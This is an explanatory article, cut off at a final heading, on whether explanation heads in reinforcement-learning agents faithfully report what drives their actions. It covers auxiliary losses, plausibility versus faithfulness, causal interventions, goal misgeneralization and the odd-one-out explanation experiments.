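# Explanation heads in reinforcement-learning agents and whether they report what drives the agent's actions

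## What an explanation head is and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation head is an extra output on a reinforcement-learning agent that produces a description of the agent's situation or a reason for its behaviour, usually as short text. It takes its input from the same internal representation as the output that selects actions. Researchers add explanation heads to help agents learn and to give people a readable account of what the agent is doing. Whether a head serves the second purpose depends on how its text relates to the computation that selects the action.

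### The parts of an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment over many time steps and learns to collect more reward, a number that the environment returns. At step t the agent receives an observation x_t and a reward r_t, and it produces an action a_t. For example, an agent might be in a small building of coloured rooms. Its observations are camera images from where it stands, its actions are steps and turns, and it receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a key in one of the rooms.

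*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definitions. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy π assigns a probability to each available action. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy.

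An agent usually can't tell which action is best from a single camera image. If it saw a key in the red room ten steps ago and now faces a blank wall, the best action depends on what it saw earlier as well as on what it sees now, so it needs a memory. Such a setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) writes the memory as an internal state m_t, which the agent updates with each new observation x_{t+1}: m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t).

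In the agent's neural network, an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a memory module combines that list with information from earlier steps. Together they form the trunk, whose output is m_t. Small sets of output layers, called heads, take m_t as input. The policy head h computes the action probabilities, π_t = h(m_t). The value head estimates the expected return, which the learning algorithm compares with actual outcomes as a baseline.

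The action pathway is all the computation through which an observation affects the action while the agent is running. Here it consists of the encoder, the memory and the policy head. The value head is not part of it, so an engineer could delete the value head after training and the agent would act exactly as before. Like the value head, the explanation head shares the trunk but plays no part in choosing actions.

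### Training the head

The explanation head g maps m_t to a probability distribution over possible outputs, and the explanation z_t is a sample from that distribution. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022), g is a small recurrent network that generates a sentence from the same memory output that feeds the policy and value heads. During training the head needs a target sentence, such as "The key is in the red room". The target comes from a label source, which can be the simulator's own program, a human annotator or some quantity that the agent itself computes.

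The training signal for the head is a loss, a number that training pushes down. For a target of n words y_1 … y_n it is normally the cross-entropy

L_aux = −[log q(y_1) + log q(y_2) + … + log q(y_n)],

where q(y_i) is the probability that the head gave to the i-th target word. The loss is small when the head puts high probability on the right words. It is an auxiliary loss: its gradient can shape the trunk, but the agent does not need the head's output in order to act. Training then minimises a joint loss,

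L = L_RL + β·L_aux,

in which L_RL gathers the ordinary reinforcement-learning terms and β sets how much the text counts.

The recipe is older than explanation heads. Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on one weighted sum of losses over shared parameters, with auxiliary tasks that had nothing to do with language; one was to predict the next reward, and the agent used that predictor for nothing except shaping its features. A current version with text comes from Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, who write the sum out in full:

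L = L_PG + c_v·L_V − c_e·H + λ_st·L_ST.

The first three terms make up L_RL: a policy loss, a loss for the value estimate and a bonus H to keep the policy from becoming too certain too early. The last term is the text loss, with λ_st in place of β. The size of β is hard to interpret without knowing how the text loss is computed. Lampinen and colleagues sum it over the words of a sentence, whereas Nasir and colleagues average it over 90 token positions. In most of their experiments, Lampinen and colleagues set β to 0.033 so that the text loss roughly matched the reinforcement-learning losses early in training.

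Which parameters each term affects matters more here. Training computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would change the loss, and then adjusts the parameter to reduce the loss. L_RL does not depend on the explanation head's parameters, and L_aux does not depend on those of the policy or value head, so the trunk's parameters are the only ones that both losses affect.

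| Parameters | Gradient they receive |
|---|---|
| Policy head and value head | from L_RL only |
| Explanation head | from β·L_aux only |
| Trunk | from L_RL and β·L_aux, added together |

So reward never corrects the text. If the agent in the coloured rooms walks to the wrong room while its head produces the correct sentence about the key, L_RL penalises the walk, but L_aux does not penalise the sentence, because it matches the label. No term in L compares the text with the computation that selected the action.

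### Where the gradient stops

People attach readable outputs to agents in three ways, and the arrangements differ in what they can change.

Researchers train a post hoc decoder after they have finished training the agent. They freeze the agent, record its representations and train the decoder on them as a separate readout. Because the agent's parameters stay fixed, the decoder cannot change what the agent represents or does.

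A head with a stopped gradient trains alongside the agent, but the engineer blocks its gradient at the trunk. A stop-gradient operation passes m_t forward unchanged and treats its derivative as zero, so the trunk's second term in the table becomes zero. Das, Carnevale and colleagues built a head of this kind in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020). Their decoder starts from the agent's memory state, receives a question such as "What shape is the red object?" and produces a one-word answer, while the agent itself learns only to explore. They blocked the gradient to find out what information exploring and predicting had already put into the memory. Given the same random numbers, an agent with such a head ends training with the same trunk and policy as an agent without one. The practical advantage over a post hoc decoder is that engineers can read the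 head's output throughout training.

When the head is trained jointly, the gradient from L_aux reaches the trunk and changes the agent. Das and colleagues also trained this version for comparison, and treated it as an upper bound on how well an agent could answer the questions. The trunk may come to hold information that reward alone would have left out, or organise information differently. Since the policy head takes the trunk's output as input, behaviour can change too. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same route for auxiliary tasks in general, which don't change the policy directly but shape the encoder's features, and these could then affect what the agent does. Roy and colleagues note that researchers could stop the gradient but often choose not to, because it helps the trunk learn.

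Even a jointly trained explanation head affects the agent's actions only through training. Once the parameters are fixed, deleting the head or replacing it with a generator of random words leaves m_t, the policy head's input, and the action probabilities unchanged. Learning to explain may therefore have changed the agent's behaviour, even though the explanations it now produces have no effect on its actions.

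### Convincing, true and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Readers can confuse the two. A person who reads "The key is in the red room" while the agent walks towards the red room will probably take the sentence as the reason for the walk. The paper is about language-processing models, but one of its cases is very similar to an explanation head. In it, an added component learns from example explanations to generate text about a model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg say that plausibility dominates in this case and that nothing guarantees faithfulness.

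The gap between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when someone relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, since an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

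A third property of an explanation head's output is whether it is true about the world. Suppose the agent has learned to follow the left-hand wall, which in this building leads to the red room. The key is in that room, the trunk represents that fact, and the head outputs it as the explanation. The explanation is true and convincing, but it gives the wrong reason for the agent's walk to the room.

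Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human ratings of explanations nor human-provided correct answers. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Correct answers rest on an assumption about what the model ought to do. An explanation head's accuracy is its agreement with labels. Even when those labels come from a simulator, accuracy measures whether the text is right about the environment, so a head in the wall-following agent could score perfectly without being faithful.

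An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would lead them to trust the right answers, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the model decides.

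Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, since an explanation approximates a process and loses information. They call for measures of how faithful an explanation is, but researchers have not agreed on one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models. A claim that an agent's explanation is faithful is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure is meant.

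### Observing an explanation and changing it

Roy and colleagues give two measures of faithfulness for agents with a readable output. One, correlational faithfulness, is the degree to which the agent's behaviour agrees with the explanation when nobody interferes. To measure it, one checks whether the agent acts consistently with the head's output, z. A bus's destination sign is faithful in this sense. Each morning the driver gets a duty sheet, sets the sign from it and drives the route on it, so passengers who board a bus marked "Harbour" arrive at the harbour.

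Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour follows the explanation when someone changes the explanation from outside. To test it, one replaces z with a different value z' and checks whether the agent acts consistently with z' rather than z. The bus sign fails this test because switching it to "Airport" does not send the bus to the airport. A working thermostat passes because turning the dial from 18 to 22 degrees makes the heating warm the house to 22.

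Changing a variable in this way is called an intervention, usually written do(z = z'). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as a substitution. In a causal model, every variable has a rule that computes it from its causes. The intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. The variable's usual causes no longer affect it, but anything that depends on the variable responds to the new value.

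Seeing that z has some value and setting it to that value can give very different answers. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) has a minimal case, in which a common cause U equals 1 with probability p, and two variables X and Y each simply copy U. Then

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p.

If we observe that X = 1, we know that U was 1 and so Y must be 1 too, but if we set X to 1 ourselves, we learn nothing about U and the probability that Y = 1 doesn't change. For example, if 30 per cent of the duty sheets are for the harbour, every bus that an onlooker sees marked "Harbour" goes there, but if a prankster sets that sign on buses chosen at random, 30 per cent of those buses go there.

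This kind of test is unusually easy to run on a neural network, because a researcher can pause the computation just after the head produces z_t, replace z_t with z', and let the rest run unchanged. The same test works for any internal variable. If changing the variable while holding all else fixed changes the action, the variable is a driver of the action. Causal faithfulness also requires the new behaviour to follow what the new text describes. If replacing "red room" with "blue room" makes the agent spin on the spot, the text is a driver of the action but is not causally faithful.

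Both measures also require the researcher to decide which behaviour fits which text before calculating a score. "The key is in the blue room" predicts that an agent will walk to the blue room only if that agent goes after keys, and a report of only the agent's coordinates predicts hardly anything about what it will do.

Roy and colleagues consider causal faithfulness the much stronger property, because it lets a person check an explanation while the agent is running by changing the explanation and watching what the agent does. They think this is especially useful in situations that differ from training, where a correlation found earlier may no longer hold. Their method, Causal Self-Talk, trains an agent to use its explanation as an input.

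If an explanation head is not on the action pathway, what can a true and well-correlated text tell us about what drives the agent's actions? And what must a designer change in the network or its training so that changing the text changes the action in the way the text describes?

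## Why sharing a representation does not show what drives the action

The explanation head and the policy head both take the trunk's output as input, but that output is a long list of numbers, and the two heads can depend on different parts of it. The text may therefore describe information that the policy head doesn't use, even if the text and the action agree for thousands of steps.

### The common cause

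Let m be the trunk's output at one time step, z the text sampled from the explanation head and a the action sampled from the policy head. A causal diagram of the step has an arrow from m to z, an arrow from m to a, and none between z and a:

z ← m → a

Replacing z with some other text z' cuts the arrow from m to z and leaves the rule for a alone, so

P(a | m, do(z = z')) = P(a | m)

whatever z' is. The same holds at later steps, because z is not an input to the agent's memory update. Roy and colleagues therefore call it "structurally impossible" for a plain decoder of this kind to have causal faithfulness. The only exception lies outside the network. If a person reads "The key is in the red room" and opens that room's door, the text has affected the agent through the environment.

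The diagram also accounts for any agreement between text and action. With m held fixed, the two samples are independent:

P(z, a | m) = P(z | m) · P(a | m).

If the text and the action match over an episode, it is because both change with m from step to step. So m is their common cause, as the duty sheet was for the bus's sign and route.

This doesn't yet show what the two outputs have in common, because m contains many variables. Both heads may depend on the same variable, or on two variables whose values usually match because the environment links them. An observer would see the same agreement in both cases.

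### What the argument proves

The common-cause argument proves only that an explanation head's text does not cause the agent's action. This follows from the network's wiring and needs no experiment. People often confuse this claim with the claim that the text misreports what does cause the action, but whether it does is an empirical question that can't be answered from the wiring.

An explanation head can correctly report what drives an agent's action even if changing its text would not affect the action. Similarly, a thermometer can show the correct temperature even though moving its needle by hand does not warm the room. If the policy acts on the key's position and the head reports that position, the text correctly identifies what drives the action.

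To test whether an explanation head reports what drives the action, we can change the driver inside the trunk and see whether the text changes with it. We first have to identify the driver through experiments on the action pathway. Replacing the text doesn't help, because when the head is off that pathway, the action stays the same whether or not the driver appears in the text.

Unlike a thermometer, whose reading depends physically on the temperature, the explanation head is trained only to match its labels. If further training made the policy rely on some cue other than the key's position, the text loss would not penalise the head for producing the same sentences as before. Its reports could then become wrong about what drives the action while remaining just as accurate against the labels.

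### Two agents with the same explanations

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right at a series of junctions. The key is on the left at half of them and on the right at the rest, and the floor is either yellow or grey. In 95 per cent of training states, a yellow floor goes with a key on the left and a grey floor with a key on the right. In the other 5 per cent, the pairing is reversed. The trunk represents both the floor colour and the key's position.

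Agent A turns left on yellow and right on grey, and its policy does not use the key's position. Agent B turns towards the key, but random noise reverses 5 per cent of its actions. Both agents have explanation heads that always report the key's side correctly, with sentences such as "The key is on the left".

The two agents look alike during training. Each reaches the key 95 per cent of the time, so they earn the same reward, and each produces perfectly accurate text. In both agents, the text also agrees with the action 95 per cent of the time. They disagree in agent A when the floor colour doesn't match the key, and in agent B when the noise changes the action.

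| Measurement | Agent A (floor colour) | Agent B (key position) |
|---|---|---|
| Text and action agree in training | 95% | 95% |
| They agree at junctions where the floor is misleading | 0% | 95% |
| They agree when floor colour and key position are independent | 50% | 95% |
| Action matches the new text after someone reverses the text | 5% | 5% |
| Action matches the new value after someone flips the key-position variable in the trunk | 5% | 95% |

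An observer can find the difference between the agents in the training data, but only by thinking to check floor colour. In 1,000 junctions, each agent's turn contradicts its own text about 50 times. All of agent A's mismatches occur at the 50 junctions with misleading floors, while only two or three of agent B's do. If the two cues had agreed in every training state, the data would not show this difference.

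Choosing the floor colours at random also separates the agents, because agent A's turns then have nothing to do with the key.

Reversing the text changes neither agent's action, so the action matches the new text only in the 5 per cent of cases where it contradicted the old one. The test therefore does not distinguish the two agents, although agent B's text names what drives its action and agent A's does not.

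Flipping the key-position variable while leaving the floor-colour variable unchanged directly tests which one drives the action. Agent B turns the other way, and agent A acts as before. A real network has no labelled variable for the key's position, so researchers have to find the variable before they can change it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes training a linear classifier on a policy's features, then editing the features along the direction it finds to see whether the action changes as predicted.

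Reinforcement learning does produce agents like A. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, an arcade-like game where the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Throughout training, an explanation head on this agent could have produced "The coin is at the right-hand end", which would have been true and fitted the agent's behaviour.

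They also found that this agent's policy did not simply follow its value estimate. The value estimate was highest when the agent stood next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. If the policy had been directing the agent to the states with the highest value estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Someone who read the value estimate as the agent's goal would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

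Training on correlated cues doesn't always produce an agent like A. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the tests. An agent that met misleading floors 5 per cent of the time might therefore learn to use the key. In a maze game, though, their agent kept relying on the top right corner when the reward was only somewhere near it, until the region of possible reward positions became quite large.

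Robot policies that take written instructions are a closer parallel to agent A, although they learn from demonstrations rather than from reward. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to ask for a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four policies went for the originally requested object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the newly requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent.

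Jiang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of two of these policies, and the classifiers identified the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy. If the instruction was to pick up the ketchup and the arm reached for the milk, a readout of those representations would still have identified the ketchup as the requested object.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, on the original tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. So the instruction still affected how well the robot performed, even though it rarely determined which object the robot chose. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have found the causal mechanism behind the failure.

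### What a shared trunk contains

In agent A, the trunk represents the key's position although the policy doesn't use it. This can happen when another output uses the information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* for the two outputs that most such agents have, the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic).

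A policy and a value estimate can need different information, as in the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part and receives more reward for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The policy depends only on whether the current part is good or defective. The value estimate has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts remain, but that number does not help the agent judge the current part. An agent whose policy received only the most compact representation sufficient for predicting value would do best to reject everything.

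An explanation head that shares a trunk with the action head could learn to produce "Three parts remain". The sentence would be true, and the trunk would need to encode the number of remaining parts, but the decision to accept or reject would not depend on that number.

Garcin and colleagues tested whether trained agents show this difference. They used three algorithms, each in two versions, one in which the policy and value estimate shared a trunk and one in which each had its own. The agents trained on the 16 Procgen games, which include CoinRun, with 200 levels per game. After training, they sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated how much information each trunk's output carried about several quantities.

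Their measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of values. It is zero when the variables are independent. For the junction agents, the mutual information between text and action is about 0.71 bits in both A and B, out of a maximum of 1. Like the agreement rate, it measures association and cannot reveal the driver.

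The table gives their results for PPO, a widely used algorithm, as changes from the shared trunk.

| Information in the trunk's output | Policy's own trunk | Value estimate's own trunk |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two outputs come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

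A separate policy trunk kept more information about actions than a shared trunk did, and almost none of the information that links one step to the next. A separate trunk for the value estimate kept less information about actions and more of the information that links steps. Separating the trunks also improved performance. Extra parameters don't fully explain the improvement, because an agent with separate trunks outperformed a shared-trunk agent with four times as many parameters.

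The 37 per cent rise in value information looks odd, since the policy no longer shared a trunk with the value estimate. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The policy's trunk might have become better at extracting value information, or the agent might have started visiting situations whose observations contained more of it. They found that the policy's trunk extracted almost the same fraction of the available value information in both setups, 89.3 per cent with a shared trunk and 90.1 per cent with separate ones. They concluded that the value estimate, which served as a baseline in training the policy, had influenced which data the agent collected. So a trunk can hold more information about something simply because the observations contain more of it.

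These results make it likely that a shared trunk contains information the policy does not need. Mutual information measures what is present in the trunk's output, so the results do not identify what any particular policy uses. The agents also had no explanation heads. A text output may need information that differs even more from what the policy needs, since its labels can describe anything the designer chooses.

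### Three sources of error

An explanation head's text can fail to identify what drives the agent's action because of what the trunk contains, where the labels come from, or what the head computes. A post hoc decoder can fail in all three ways, but joint training affects each one differently.

Agent A's head decodes information that the policy does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way this can happen in neural networks generally, when a representation contains information "leftover" from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. A decoder trained after the agent can find such information only if the agent's training or observations put it there. When the head is trained jointly with the agent, the text loss can also add information to the trunk that no other output needs.

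One auxiliary loss that Garcin and colleagues tested made distances between representations reflect differences in the value of states. When they applied it to the policy's own trunk in PPO, the trunk extracted 84.7 per cent of the available information about the training level, up from 52.3 per cent, but its share of the information about actions fell from 99.9 to 87.5 per cent. The loss generally made performance worse across the algorithms. It didn't involve text, but a text loss also changes the trunk through its gradients, so the information that the explanation head decodes may be irrelevant to the policy, and learning to represent it may even make the policy worse.

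Joint training can also reduce this error, because the policy may learn to use information that the text loss puts into the trunk. This is one reason researchers train agents on explanations. But we can't tell from the head's accuracy whether the policy does so.

The labels are another source of error when they describe the world or the task. A simulator generates "The key is on the left" from its own record of where the key is, without using any information from the agent. Labels phrased as reasons have the same problem. If the simulator's program produces "Turn left because the key is on the left", the head learns that sentence as easily in agent A as in agent B. The word "because" then expresses the programmer's view of why turning left is correct.

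A post hoc decoder trained on the same labels would give the same reason, but its failures can be evidence about the agent. If it can't recover the key's position from a frozen trunk, the trunk may not represent that position, or may represent it in a form the decoder can't use. Joint training weakens this evidence because the text loss pushes the trunk to represent whatever the labels describe.

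Suppose a jointly trained head is right 98 per cent of the time and a head with a stopped gradient is right 60 per cent of the time. Joint training gives more accurate text, but the stopped-gradient result is the better guide to what the agent would have represented without the text loss.

Accurate labels don't guarantee that the head decodes the variable they name. At the junctions, a head that decoded only the floor colour would still be right about the key 95 per cent of the time. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a similar case in robotics, where a readout always predicts a red mug's position because the mug was the only target object in its training data. The paper proposes altering the scene and applying the same readout without retraining it. If repainting the floor changed the text about the key, the head would be decoding the floor colour. Passing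 this test would show that the head decodes the key's position, but the policy could still be using something else. Both post hoc decoders and jointly trained heads need this check.

The explanation head's own layers can also compute something that the policy never computed. Suppose the trunk represents the distances to the key and the door, and the label is "The key is nearer than the door". The head can compare the two distances itself. If the policy uses only the distance to the door, the text describes a comparison that is not part of the action pathway.

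Researchers who study post hoc decoders have worried about this for years. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the usual advice, which is to prefer linear decoders because more complex ones may infer features that the network does not use. But when a linear decoder fails, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, the information may still be present in a form that the decoder can't recover well. Explanation heads that generate sentences are usually not linear, so they can do more computation of their own.

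Language models provide the clearest evidence of this error. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines methods in which one language model receives another's internal activations and answers questions about them in words. The questions, such as naming a country's currency, came from tests used in earlier work. As a control, the answering model received the original text and no activations.

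With Llama 3.1 as both models, a version trained to read activations and the control each answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average. With Ministral, the trained version averaged 61 per cent and the control 68 per cent. A correct answer on these tests was therefore no evidence that the method had revealed anything about the target model beyond its input. In a further test, the answering model knew facts that the target model did not, and it made up answers from its own knowledge.

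If a designer uses a pretrained language model as the explanation head, it may supply a sensible reason for turning left that the agent's trunk does not contain. The risk is lower with a small head that learns only from the agent's labels, because it has much less knowledge to draw on.

Joint training can move some of the explanation head's computation into the trunk. In the example with the two distances, the trunk may learn to compare them, and the policy head then receives the result. But the text loss is the same whether the comparison happens in the trunk or in the explanation head, so training may leave it in the explanation head. A designer can restrict the explanation head to a single linear layer so that it can compute little itself. Even then, agent A's explanation head could report the key's position perfectly while the agent kept following the colour of the floor.

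## Agents that learn to predict why a choice is right

Training an agent to produce text can change which information its policy uses, so an explanation head might describe a policy that the head's own training labels helped to shape. The best evidence for this comes from DeepMind experiments, now several years old, with agents that learned all their language from scratch.

Using a language output to interpret an agent is an older idea. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to find objects from written instructions, such as to pick a pink striped ladder when a pink striped chair was also present. They added an output that predicted a word of the instruction from the current camera image. They suggested that it could also make trained agents "more interpretable", because the agent would emit the words that best described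 its current view.

This output could reveal little about the agent's choices. It took its input from the vision module and bypassed the memory, so it had no access to what the agent had seen earlier. It was trained to predict the instruction word even when the camera showed something else. Hermann and colleagues found that the agent learned nothing from reward alone in millions of episodes, and that it learned fastest with word prediction and three other auxiliary tasks. They did not test whether the predicted words matched what the agent saw or did.

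### The odd-one-out tasks

Five years later, Lampinen and colleagues connected a text output to the agent's memory and trained that output on whole sentences. They mainly wanted to help the agent learn, though they thought such training might also lead to "more human-like and interpretable agent behavior". They defined an explanation as a string that relates a situation, the agent's behaviour and the abstract structure of the task. By this definition, a remark that the oven is silver is an explanation only if the colour matters to the task.

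The agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward of 1 if it chooses the odd one out. In the two-dimensional version, the objects differ in colour, shape, texture and position. One might be the only green object, while the other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The agent therefore has to consider all four objects, because a triangle looks unique until the agent has seen the other triangle. In the three-dimensional version, size replaces shape and the agent sees only what is in front of it, so it often has to compare objects from memory.

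The trunk has a convolutional network that encodes the image and a four-layer transformer that provides memory of earlier time steps. The explanation head is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. In the two-dimensional version, another head reconstructs the camera image. In the main experiments the agent never receives the explanations as input, and it needs no language at test time.

### What the sentences describe

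The simulator's program generates two types of label. One type, the property explanation, comes before the choice and lists the features of whatever object the agent is standing next to, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". It does not identify which feature, if any, makes the object unique. An agent that walks past the triangle gets the same label as one about to choose it, so even a head that predicted these labels perfectly would not show which feature the policy was using.

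Reward explanations come after the choice. If the agent was right, the label is something like "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If it was wrong, the label lists the features that the chosen object shares with others. By then the agent has received its reward, which is also an input to its memory.

The head produces a reward explanation after the agent has chosen, so the explanation cannot be the reason for the choice. It could still describe that reason accurately, as when a person explains a decision afterwards. But the label is based on the task's rule and does not depend on how the agent chose. An agent that simply goes to the nearest object will pick the odd one out about a quarter of the time, and it will then get the same label as an agent that compared all the textures. After a wrong choice, the label gives the reason the object was wrong, not what led the agent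 to it.

### How much the explanations helped

Agents with explanation heads learned the tasks far better than agents without them. In two dimensions, they chose correctly 91.3 per cent of the time by the end of training, against 61.9 per cent for the others, averaged over five training runs of each kind. In three dimensions, the figures were 92.7 and 29.5 per cent over three runs of each kind, where random choice would give about 25 per cent. Standard deviations across runs were 2.2 percentage points or less.

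The agents trained without explanations learned mainly the easiest features. In the two-dimensional rooms, they solved the task when the odd object differed in position, partly solved it for colour, and made little progress on shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues built an easier task in which only position and colour ever mattered, explanations gave no advantage.

The largest effect came in a task where the agent must run experiments. Each episode has four trials and one hidden dimension, which is colour, shape or texture. On every trial, only an object that is unique in the hidden dimension earns a reward. In the first three trials, the agent has a magic wand that can change one feature of one object. If the agent turns one of four red objects blue, chooses it and gets no reward, it can rule out colour. In the fourth trial, the wand does not work, a different object is unique in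 each dimension, and the right choice earns a reward of 10.

On the easiest levels, agents with explanations made the right final choice 96.9 per cent of the time. On the hardest levels, the objects' features start in pairs. When the agent changes one object, its former partner becomes unique, and the agent must then choose that partner. Agents with explanations succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time on these levels. Agents without explanations stayed at about 24 per cent on both the easiest and the hardest levels. There were four runs of each kind of agent.

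The reward explanations in this task also name the hidden dimension, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". Such a label can contain information the agent does not have. After a first experiment has ruled out colour, the dimension could still be shape or texture, and the head can only guess. If the two are equally common, the head will name the wrong one about half the time, in the same confident wording as when the agent has worked out the answer.

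Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether arbitrary text would help. They trained some agents on sentences chosen at random from those that could occur in the current room, regardless of what the agent was doing. These agents learned much more slowly in the basic two-dimensional task and learned nothing in the experimentation task. Sentences unrelated to the room did not help in any task tested. The benefit therefore depended on sentences that fitted both the situation and the agent's behaviour, though these comparisons rest on only three runs of each kind.

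In three dimensions, however, agents trained only on property explanations did about as well as those trained on both property and reward explanations. A head that only lists an object's features can therefore improve the policy without naming what the policy depends on. But in the experimentation task, agents learned the hard levels only if their labels included reward explanations.

In a further test, agents that received the explanations as input did no better than agents without explanations. Agents that received the explanations as both input and targets did worse than agents that had them only as targets, presumably because they could copy the text from input to output without learning the structure of the task. Giving an agent its explanations as input means they can affect its actions, but does not ensure that the policy learns anything useful from them.

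### Training on one feature at a time

The experiment that bears most directly on what drives the policy uses a different training set. In every training room, the correct object is unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent can earn full reward by following any of the three. In the test, one object is unique in colour, another in shape, a third in texture, and a fourth in none of these. The agent's choice shows which feature its policy follows.

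Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. All four groups earned reward by the same rule. The table shows each group's average over three runs.

| Object chosen in the test | Agents trained without explanations | Agents trained on explanations of that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Unique in colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
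| Unique in shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Unique in texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, the easiest feature. With explanations, each group followed the feature in its labels more than 85 per cent of the time, although the reward did not favour that feature.

This is the best case for explanation heads. Here, labels about shape produced a policy that mostly follows shape, whereas the agent in the junction example followed the floor's colour and produced true sentences about the key that had no effect on its policy. A person who read the head's explanations about shape and concluded that the agent goes by shape would usually be right. The test separates the features, so correlated cues can't account for the agreement.

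The labels probably did more than change how the agents explored and so what they learned from. Garcin and colleagues found that a value estimate can affect a policy in this way. But in a 2023 follow-up, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, the agents learned by imitating recorded behaviour from a hand-designed expert, so their labels could not change which situations they encountered in training. They still followed the feature that their labels described when the test separated the features.

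Learning to predict explanations more likely affects the policy through the trunk. In the basic two-dimensional task, the text loss fell substantially before the agent mastered the task. This fits the idea that predicting the sentences makes a feature easy to extract from the trunk, and that the policy then learns to use it. Studies of other networks lend this some support. Lampinen (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that networks tend to represent the features they learn first more strongly, even when they eventually learn all of them equally well. According to *Representation biases* (2025), the gap between an easy and a hard feature narrows if the network learns the hard one first.

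If a network can represent one feature more strongly than another merely because it learned that feature earlier, the strength of a representation is a poor guide to its importance in the computation.

### Influence during training and at run time

The experiment establishes that the choice of labels influences the finished policy. It is easy to mistake this for an influence of the head's sentences on the agent's choices, but the two involve different interventions. Let d be the feature that the labels describe, and let θ(d) be the parameters that training on those labels produces. The finished agent then chooses object a, given its observations x, with probability

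P(a | x; θ(d)).

Lampinen and colleagues changed d, trained new agents and found that this probability changed. A test of whether the sentence influences an agent's actions at run time would instead replace the sentence in a trained agent while keeping its parameters fixed. The replacement would not change the agent's actions, because the agent does not use the sentence to choose them.

Both results hold for the same agent. Learning to predict explanations during training may improve how it acts later, but an explanation it produces after an action can't change that action.

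The sentences may still be correct reports even though they don't affect the agent's choices. If we take a sentence about shape as a claim that shape drove the choice, the sentences from the agents in the table are correct about as often as the percentages suggest. But those percentages are averages over many episodes, and a person who relies on an explanation usually wants to know about one particular choice.

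The labels for an agent in the shape group mention only shape, so its explanation head has had no training in producing anything else. On average, such an agent fails to pick the object with the unique shape in one test out of eight. It may be following colour in those tests, but the head would presumably still produce a sentence about shape. The sentence therefore can't be used to tell these exceptions from the other tests, and it provides no more evidence about which feature drove a choice than a record of which labels the engineers used.

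An ordinary explanation head would be more informative, since its labels mention different features in different episodes. Experiments could then test whether its sentences track the agent's choices.

### Do the sentences match the choices?

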